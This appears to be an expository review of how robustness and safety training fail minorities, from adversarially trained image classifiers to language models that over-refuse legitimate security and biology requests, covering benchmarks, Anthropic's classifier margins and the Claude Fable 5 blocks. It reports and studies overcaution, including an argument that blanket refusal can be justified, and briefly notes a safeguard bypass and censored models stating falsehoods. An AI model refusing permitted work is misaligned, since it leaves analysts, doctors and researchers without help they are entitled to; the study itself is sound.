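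With the full training set, adversarially trained networks mostly memorise the hard images. Lee and colleagues found that a network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it was trained on them, but scored 0% when they were left out of training. They also found that a larger perturbation budget made the hard images much harder to fit but had little effect on the easy ones. They proved that, in a simple linear model, this gap widens as the budget grows.

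Anyone who wants a high robustness score therefore has a reason to discard hard images. Removing the hardest 10,000 from the full set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and left clean accuracy unchanged.

An image can be hard to classify without being rare. Some hard images have the wrong label, and a model should ignore those. Others may be ordinary pictures that resemble another class. But legitimate, unusual examples are also likely to be hard, and a procedure that removes images by difficulty cannot distinguish them from labelling mistakes.

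### Repairs

Most repairs change the training objective to emphasize the classes that the network gets wrong. Fair Robust Learning, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives such classes more weight in the loss and changes their perturbation budgets. Worst-class training adjusts the weights during training to improve whichever class is doing worst. Balance Adversarial Training also uses weights, and accounts for which wrong answers an attack tends to produce. Ma and colleagues (2022) instead added a penalty for differences between the classes' error rates under attack.

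Zhao and colleagues changed the labels. An ordinary label assigns 100% to the true class, while a soft label might assign it 80% and split the rest among the other classes. A sharper label, closer to 100%, makes the network learn the class more strongly. In a preliminary test, they first moved 20% away from the true class in every label, then tried moving only 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average stayed at about 52%. Their full method takes soft labels from a larger robust network and adjusts the sharpness for each class during training.

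The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 and includes two, TRADES and plain distillation, that do nothing special for weak classes. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances the loss on clean images against a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Plain distillation trains a small network on the soft labels of a larger robust one.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
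|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 67.6% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| Plain distillation | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 82.3% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| Worst-class training | 81.1% | 69.4% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 86.7% | 72.3% | 48.2% | 20.7% |
| Distillation with class-specific labels | 83.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

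Under attack, TRADES and plain distillation already achieve much of the large improvement that class-specific repairs seem to make over standard adversarial training. Adjusting the labels by class raises plain distillation's worst-class result by 5.5 points and lowers its average by one point.

The results on clean images are less encouraging. An ordinary network scores 86.3% on its worst class, and the best repair method reaches 72.3%. Each method recovers less than half of the accuracy lost on that class through adversarial training.

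The repairs also work less well when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, worst-class training lowered average clean accuracy from 57.2% to 46.0%, and even accuracy on the worst tenth of classes fell from 29.3% to 25.6%. Zhao and colleagues' method raised robust accuracy on the worst tenth from 2.3% to only 5.6%.

Lee and colleagues recommend what looks like the opposite. To raise average robustness, they soften each image's label in proportion to its difficulty, so that the network doesn't memorise hard images. Zhao and colleagues sharpen the labels of hard classes to raise the robustness of the worst classes. The two methods could be combined, since hard classes also contain easy images, but softening the label of every difficult image might weaken the classes that most need help.

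None of these experiments used rare classes. In the two-class model, equal weights fully undo the effect of rarity on clean recall, because only the boundary has moved. The partial recovery on CIFAR-10 suggests that hard classes have another problem, perhaps that the features separating them are fragile. A rare class with fragile features would have both problems. To test this directly, one could remove most of the images of one class from a balanced dataset, and repeat this for easy and hard classes at several budgets.

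### Spurious features and the groups that lack them

A model that relies on a spurious feature, such as the background, can do well on a class as a whole and still fail on the minority of cases that lack it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make this worse.

Their explanation starts with a model that predicts a number y by multiplying each feature in x by a weight in θ and adding up the results. The largest error an attacker can cause is

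|y − θ·x| + ε × (size of θ)

The size of θ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights under an ℓ2 budget, and the sum of the weights' absolute values under an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose that y equals a core feature and that a spurious feature nearly always has the same value. The table shows how much error an attacker with a budget of 1 can add.

| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Added error, ℓ2 | Added error, ℓ∞ |
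|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.33, if the spurious feature is three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An ℓ2 attacker can make only a limited total change across all features, so a model that divides its weight between two features is harder to mislead. This protection can outweigh the harm from the spurious feature sometimes being wrong. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the maximum amount at once, so dividing the weight brings no benefit, and the spurious feature's occasional errors make it better to use the core feature alone.

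This changes if the spurious feature is larger in scale, because the model can then make the same prediction with a smaller weight, so a change of fixed size affects the prediction less. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the model therefore shifts towards relying on spurious features only when they are larger in scale than the core ones, much as in Tramèr and colleagues' example of a large spurious feature in handwritten digits.

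Moayeri and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with two core and three spurious features. When they broke the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an animal and its background but not of an animal's shape and colour.

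### Tests on twenty robust networks

The team then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two network sizes, two norms and five budgets for each norm. Robust networks are less accurate in general, so a fall in accuracy on unusual pictures would not by itself show that those pictures were affected more. The team therefore compared each network's accuracy on unusual pictures with its accuracy on ordinary ones.

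The tests used two sets of unusual pictures. One set was ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects object and background alike. The other, ObjectNet, contains household objects that people photographed at home in odd positions and unfamiliar settings. On the damaged photographs, every network kept roughly the same fraction of its ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, robust networks kept a smaller fraction than the other networks did, so they had more trouble specifically when the usual context was missing.

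Another test changed only the background, placing each object in front of one taken from either another picture of its own class or a picture of a random class. Switching to random-class backgrounds lowered accuracy more for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks than for ordinary networks of the same design, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The larger ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the same design trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

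Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, allows a direct comparison between groups. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Moayeri and colleagues trained only the final layer of each network on these pictures, then compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures. The accuracy gap was larger than in the ordinary network for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks, and it mostly grew with the budget.

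Every network's final layer was trained on the same biased pictures, so the differences must come from the earlier layers. But this doesn't show that adversarial training erased the information about the bird. Retraining the final layer on unbiased pictures, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with ordinary networks, would show whether the twenty robust networks still represent the bird as well as ordinary ones do.

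Networks may even score better on standard robustness tests by relying on context. In a separate experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that red usually went with five of the classes and green with the other five. They trained ordinary networks on several versions of the data, varying how reliably the tint matched the class. A more reliable tint raised accuracy on similarly tinted test images, and the gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times as large. A network can therefore get a better robustness score by using a feature that fails in a minority of cases, as long as the test images have the same bias as the training images.

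### When a budget weakens a spurious feature

The results for ℓ∞ budgets are weaker, and in some of Moayeri and colleagues' tests on a wider network, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background instead. Their theory does not explain this, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible reason.

They studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how far apart each feature placed the two classes. To make the mathematics manageable, instead of using adversarial training, they trained a classifier on clean data, used it to alter the data, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

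Their results partly agree with Moayeri and colleagues'. ℓ2 changes generally reduced accuracy on the new data. ℓ∞ changes also reduced it when the spurious feature separated the classes better than the core one and nearly always agreed with the label. But ℓ∞ changes could improve accuracy when the spurious feature's correlation with the label was only moderate, or even when it was strong if the core feature separated the classes better.

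The soft-thresholding rule for linear classifiers may explain why. It subtracts the budget from every feature's strength, which widens the ratio between stronger and weaker features. With a budget of 0.3, a core feature of strength 1 and a spurious one of strength 0.5 become 0.7 and 0.2, so the spurious feature falls from half the strength of the core one to less than a third. If the strengths are swapped, the spurious feature goes from twice as strong as the core one to 3.5 times as strong.

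Standard adversarial training gave similar results in Wang and colleagues' simulations, so the two-step shortcut is probably not misleading. But the simulations used only artificial data with two features, and it is hard to measure how well core and spurious features separate classes in real photographs. The tests on twenty networks are still the best evidence about image networks, and they suggest that ℓ2 budgets have a harmful effect and ℓ∞ budgets a mixed one.

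### Groups of people

For groups of people, the answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers did not receive sex as an input, and attacks could change only numerical entries, such as age and hours worked.

After ordinary training, a linear classifier predicted a high income 19.0 percentage points more often for men than for women. After adversarial training, the gap on clean data was 18.5 points. An attack widened the gap to 23.9 points for the ordinary classifier but only to 19.2 for the adversarially trained one. A small neural network gave nearly the same results. On this measure, adversarial training did no harm on clean data and prevented most of the damage from an attack.

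The results for recall are less reassuring. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the ordinary linear classifier correctly identified a larger share of men than of women, with a gap of 12.2 percentage points. After adversarial training, the gap was 17.3 points. In the neural network, it rose only from 8.0 to 8.7 points. These figures are averages of three runs that varied by more than four points, so some of the increase may be due to chance. However, Rivas and Frank cite earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues in which adversarial training increased a related measure of unfairness on the same records.

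Rivas and Frank also changed the training objective to limit the gap in predictions. At a middle setting, this halved the linear classifier's gap on clean data to 9.1 points. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its recall for high and low earners) fell from 74.0% to 69.1%. The difference in recall reversed, and recall was now 3.0 points higher for high-earning women than for high-earning men. Rivas and Frank proved that two groups can have equal rates of positive predictions and still differ in recall by anything from 0 to 100 points.

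## When safety training refuses legitimate but unusual requests

Safety training can also fail a minority of people without much effect on a model's average performance. Those most at risk are people whose ordinary work resembles wrongdoing, such as security analysts who take malicious software apart, doctors who ask about fatal doses and biologists who study toxins. Their questions use many of the same words as harmful requests, so a language model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in any wording may refuse them too, which researchers call over-refusal.

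### How far the parallel with images goes

Let h be a harmful request and R(h) the set of all its rewordings, which plays the part that the budget ε plays for images. Safety training tries to get a refusal everywhere in R(h) while keeping the model helpful on legitimate requests g. Written like the formula for adversarial training, the goal is to minimise

average over h of [ max over r in R(h) of L(θ, r, refuse) ] + average over g of L(θ, g, help)

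The part before the plus sign corresponds to robust accuracy and the part after it to clean accuracy. The two accuracies conflict when a legitimate request falls inside R(h), or so close to it that the model cannot tell the request from those inside.

In computer security, a legitimate request and a harmful one can have identical wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", a question about how malicious software stays on a computer. A defender asks it to learn how to remove the software, and an attacker asks it to learn how to write some. A model that receives only this question has to treat both people alike, just as no image classifier can separate two classes if an attacker can change the images enough to make them identical.

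Some developers deliberately build in something like a perturbation budget. Anthropic runs its Claude models alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets these classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only this "safety margin", not the dangerous material behind it. A wider margin protects against larger evasions but also blocks more legitimate requests, much as a larger ε does.

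### Where the parallel breaks down

Nobody can measure the width of that margin the way they can measure ε, because changing one word can make a safe request dangerous, and rewriting the whole request may not change its purpose. So no calculation predicts which legitimate requests safety training will make a model refuse.

Refusing legitimate users can also be the right decision, which is hard to say of missing a lung nodule. Suppose that a fraction p of the people who send a particular text are malicious. Helping one of them does harm H, and refusing a legitimate user loses a benefit B. If the text is all the evidence there is, refusing everyone is better when

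p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is 10,000 times B, refusal becomes worthwhile once about one sender in 10,000 is malicious, even though it turns away 9,999 legitimate users for each malicious one. The argument depends on accurate estimates of p and H, which are hard to check from outside a company.

Developers can also list what they intend to block and test whether the system does so. In a post on its security classifiers, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

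| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow, with some false alarms |

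No one made such a list before adversarially training a chest X-ray classifier. Because Khakzar and colleagues tested each disease separately, they found that the training had made the classifier worse at detecting nodules, which they would otherwise have missed.

A language model can also take into account who is asking, which an X-ray classifier doesn't need to do. Anthropic gives some vetted users a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The model therefore still has the blocked abilities, at least where safety classifiers do the blocking.

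### What an average hides

If a system receives a million requests, 100 of which are harmful, and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests. Even if it also blocks all 100 harmful ones, only about 2% of its blocks are correct, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

The errors need not fall evenly. Suppose that 10,000 of the legitimate requests come from security work, and that the system blocks 10% of those:

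| Legitimate requests | Number | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Everything else | 989,900 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| All | 999,900 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

Security work makes up 1% of the traffic but a fifth of the wrongful blocks, so a security request is about 25 times as likely as any other to be wrongly blocked. If the rate of wrongful blocks rose to 40% for security work and fell to 0.1% for everything else, the average would still be 0.5%.

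Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, used classifiers that blocked some questions about science and security and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blocks made Fable 5 almost useless for some scientists but barely affected its overall score in independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 75.14% on its overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 74.92% when every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting blocks as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

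The same figures imply that about two fifths of the correct answers on GPQA Diamond came from the substitute model, Opus 4.8. Users lost little on these questions when the substitute answered, whereas a refusal would have left them with no answer.

### From trick questions to current models

The earliest tests of over-refusal used questions that only sound dangerous. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Cui and colleagues expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench. They tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

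A later audit found no such relationship. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights on OR-Bench, XSTest and two other collections. Other language models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing benign requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.032, practically zero. The table gives OR-Bench results for five of them.

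| Model | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer benign requests than Llama-3-8B and also gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful ones. Much of Llama's over-refusal was therefore unnecessary for this level of safety. Airavata-7B refused two in five benign requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely, so indiscriminate refusal does not guarantee robustness.

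With only 21 models, though, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The two judging models also agreed much more closely on over-refusal than on harmful compliance. More importantly, comparing models from different developers mixes differences in skill with differences in caution. A better model can make fewer errors of both kinds, but reducing one kind of error in any given model may still increase the other.

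Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of several models, each with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and this one includes safety instructions. The tests did not include the separate classifiers.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with prompt | Benign requests refused, without → with prompt |
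|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

The instructions improved safety in all four models but also increased over-refusal, though this trade-off is now quite small. For Fable 5.1, they reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests by about five percentage points and increased refusals of benign requests by 0.34 percentage points. With the instructions, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of benign requests about suicide and self-harm, 0.17% of those about child safety, and none about disordered eating.

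These rates are very low, but Anthropic describes the test prompts as clearly benign. They touch on sensitive subjects but aren't borderline, so they may be as uninformative about hard cases as ordinary MNIST digits were about altered ones. A security analyst's request is often not clearly benign from the text alone.

Refusals can also depend on whom a request mentions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the benign prompts in ToxiGen, a collection about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. When a related model, Llama-3-8B, received a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, it refused on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. The group's name was apparently enough to trigger the refusal, as if it were a spurious feature that had often appeared alongside hate speech.

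### Defenders in a security contest

Campbell and colleagues studied over-refusal in real work rather than invented questions. Their 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The researchers tested three models from 2024, so the rates do not describe current ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The average of 12.2% concealed large differences between tasks:

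| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals and found them by searching for typical phrases. Some of these answers may have been useful, so the true refusal rates could be lower.

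Prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. These rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, so what looks like a crude reaction to vocabulary accounts for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals.

A prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than suspicious words and claims of permission did. Campbell and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content and trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from it. This classifier had an AUC of 0.827, while one that used only those words and claims reached 0.572, barely better than guessing. Refused prompts were also close to one another in meaning. The models had apparently learned to refuse a region of risky-sounding requests that included much defensive work. The researchers did not measure how close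 these prompts were to harmful examples in the models' training data, so the study does not show what defines the region.

Models refused more often when students said they were on the defending team or had permission. The refusal rate was 21.8% for these requests, compared with 11.6% for the others. These requests might have been riskier, so the researchers removed the statements from the same prompts, and the refusal rate dropped to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

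The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for prompts with both a suspicious word and a claim of permission. This is also the least reliable figure, because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

This finding shows why it is hard to judge requests by intent. A model that believes every claim of permission is easy to fool, but ignoring all such claims discards evidence that honest users can easily provide. Checking claims outside the conversation, as vetted-access programmes do, avoids this choice.

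### Biology

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests to help design and study proteins. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set gave the same task with different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a protein from a toxin or an organism under strict legal controls. In one set, the task was to design a molecule that binds tightly to the target. Such a molecule could be a step towards an antidote, so even the riskiest prompt had a legitimate use.

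Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. The danger of the requests can't easily explain this range, because every model received the same prompts. A model's developer mattered more than the developer's country. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, although the margin of error runs from about 6 to 78 times after accounting for similarities among each model's answers.

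A model with a high refusal rate did not necessarily distinguish well between safe and risky targets. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that separates safe from risky targets perfectly scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

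Refusal rates also don't measure how useful a partial answer is, because they only count whether a model refused. Nine of 18 models often answered the riskiest prompts with warnings and only some of the requested detail. A biologist might find such an answer useful or worthless.

One part of the study nearly tests robustness to wording. The researchers changed the system prompt in four ways and repeated 36 of the prompts on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. Anthropic, whose models were the most stable, also had by far the highest odds of refusal. This resembles the trade-off in image models, but two models from one company are a small sample.

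The stability may not come from safety training. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the refusals came from the system around the model rather than from the model's case-by-case reasoning. That would also fit Anthropic's own tests, which excluded the classifiers and found very low over-refusal rates. However, those tests used different models and easier prompts.

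When a model works as an agent, carrying out many steps without human help, one refusal can end the job. Designing a protein might involve predicting a structure, generating a backbone, choosing a sequence and simulating the result. If the model has an independent 10% chance of refusing each step, about 34% of projects stop before they finish.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that Fable 5's classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fired, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.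 The 5% figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-alarm rate, and it doesn't show how often biologists encountered false alarms.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including those from biologists doing legitimate work. Anthropic's tests had suggested that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. Building a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic preferred to release the model sooner for users outside biology.

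Users soon complained about blocked requests. *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes two bug reports, one about a session whose only input was "hello" and another about help with a security architect's résumé. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" had set off the biology safeguard. These individual reports cannot show how common such errors were, but none of the requests needed a weapons-level safeguard. Some blocks may have had causes that users could not see, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

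Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued that critics were making the wrong comparison, because without the safeguards Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 and everyone would have had the weaker model all the time.

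That is a good defence of the launch for users who got the substitute. In the inequality above, a substitute that provides 90% of the benefit, without the dangerous abilities, reduces the loss from a wrongful block to a tenth of B, so blocking is worthwhile at a tenth of the previous risk. But programmers who used the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for connecting other software to it, got no answer when a request was blocked unless they had set up a fallback. That defence also doesn't justify keeping a block once a better classifier is available.

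One Anthropic safeguard limited help with developing frontier language models, and at first users could not tell when it was active. After protests from AI researchers, including some who usually side with the company, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Anthropic explained through its developer account, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that people can get around a visible safeguard more easily, so keeping it robust would mean more false alarms.

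Another change in June closely resembled a round of adversarial training. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the security safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

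According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The new classifier therefore inconvenienced ordinary programmers to stop something the company did not consider very dangerous. It may still have been necessary to get the model back into use, since the government lifted the controls on June 30.

By contrast, Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts to comment. It then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In August, the company reported that this had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, and that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The classifier allowed most questions about symptoms,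 laboratory results and schoolwork.

Most of the blocked questions could therefore be distinguished from dangerous ones. The original classifier had a wide margin because Anthropic had not yet trained it to tell them apart. The repairs for adversarially trained image classifiers recovered far less, under half of the clean accuracy lost on the worst class of CIFAR-10. However, a reduction in blocks does not measure accuracy, and Anthropic did not report how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed.

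Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic also advised against using Fable 5 for drug development. The remedy for these researchers is a verification programme rather than a model that interprets their requests better.

Fable 5.1, released in September, blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 did. It also allowed users to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. The classifier can make this distinction from the task itself, without inferring who is asking.

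### Does safety training make models less capable?

A classifier outside a model cannot make the model reason worse on requests that the classifier lets through. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic describes their performance as effectively the same in sessions without a switch, which make up more than 95% of the total. Safety training, by contrast, changes a model's weights, so it could affect unrelated abilities.

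Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured such effects in an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on three kinds of recorded examples. The full collection had 2,199 capability examples, which showed how to complete ordinary tasks; 460 risk-handling examples, which showed how to avoid a hazard, such as a fake website, and still finish the task; and 81 refusal examples, which showed when to stop.

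The researchers trained five versions for the same number of steps. They measured success on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, and how often the agent avoided causing harm in OS-BLIND, a safety test.

| Training examples | Tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Capability and risk handling | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Capability and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
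| Capability and more refusals, instead of risk handling | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three | 49.72% | 66.30% |

Adding risk-handling examples to capability training raised task success by about four points, so safety training need not make an agent less capable. But those examples did little for safety by themselves, and most of the safety improvement came from the 81 refusals. Replacing the risk-handling examples with more refusals lowered task success by 6.5 points compared with the full mixture and did not make the agent noticeably safer.

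The safety score counts every case in which the agent avoided harm, even if it refused unnecessarily or failed at the task, so some of the apparent improvement could be over-refusal. But the version trained on all three kinds of example completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the capability-only version, so it can't have been refusing everything. Further training on ordinary tasks raised success to 54.17% and lowered harm avoidance by only two points.

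These results come from one small model, and differences of a few points may be due to chance. OSWorld measures practical computer skills rather than general reasoning, so the study does not show whether safety training makes a model worse at mathematics or science. It does show that the effect depends on what the safety examples teach, since an agent trained to work around hazards keeps more of its usefulness than one trained mostly to stop.

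### Too broad or too narrow?

The comparison with image models suggests that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If safety training is similar, it is unlikely to make models refuse unusual requests in general, and its failures may be patchy and hard to predict.

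In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that how broadly training changed the models' behaviour depended on the training material. Training older Claude models on cases similar to a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas transferred much further. It nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test that used fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite a different task.

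These experiments measured misbehaviour rather than over-refusal, so they do not show that teaching reasons would help the security analyst. They do help explain how a model can be both too cautious and too permissive. A model that has learned what harmful requests usually look like will refuse innocent ones that look similar and answer harmful ones that look different. That would explain why a model such as Airavata-7B did badly on both counts.

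## Knowledge and self-reports that safety training withholds

When a language model refuses to answer a biologist's question, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it. Evidence is conflicting on whether robustness training erases the information that image models ignore. For language models, most of the evidence suggests that safety training causes them to withhold factual knowledge rather than lose it. Some evidence, though much more contested, suggests that safety training also makes them withhold accurate reports about their own internal states.

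### Hidden or deleted?

Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous material, which researchers call unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of success. Behavioural suppression stops the model from producing the material under normal conditions, though the model may still contain it. Attenuation weakens the model's internal representation of the material. True forgetting leaves nothing to recover, even for someone with full access to the weights, and nobody yet knows how to achieve it in large language models.

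Safety training targets a model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect it to delete knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) cites studies in which such training changed the weights only slightly and hid dangerous knowledge without removing it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Factual knowledge stayed in the same places and the internal pattern for truthfulness hardly changed, but the pattern for refusal did change. Such training therefore seems to add refusal on top of existing knowledge, although a fact can weaken without moving.

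Politically censored models can withhold facts they know. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Chinese-developed Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often refused or stated falsehoods, but occasionally gave correct details they could hardly have guessed. They could also identify their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could. The researchers preferred questions that drew both true and false answers, so the result may not hold for subjects the models always refuse to discuss.

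### Survey answers behind a refusal

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested whether models also withhold what they know about public opinion. They put 864 questions from two large surveys, with 1.53 million human responses, to 26 models for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. One asks whether university is more important for a boy than for a girl. Most questions didn't deal with subjects that safety training targets, but 29 dealt directly with such subjects, including homosexuality, domestic violence and women's equality.

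The researchers used a model's probabilities when it refused to estimate what it would have answered. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible token before choosing one. Even when the most likely reply begins with "I cannot", the digits that would answer the question still get some probability. The researchers scaled up the probabilities of the valid digits to total 100%, then calculated the average answer, weighting each digit by its probability.

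Suppose a question has a scale from 1 to 4, and the model puts 96% of its probability on starting a refusal. The digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 get 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% and 1.2%. Scaled up, these become 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, which gives an average answer of 2.9. The researchers scored each answer against the survey average for that country:

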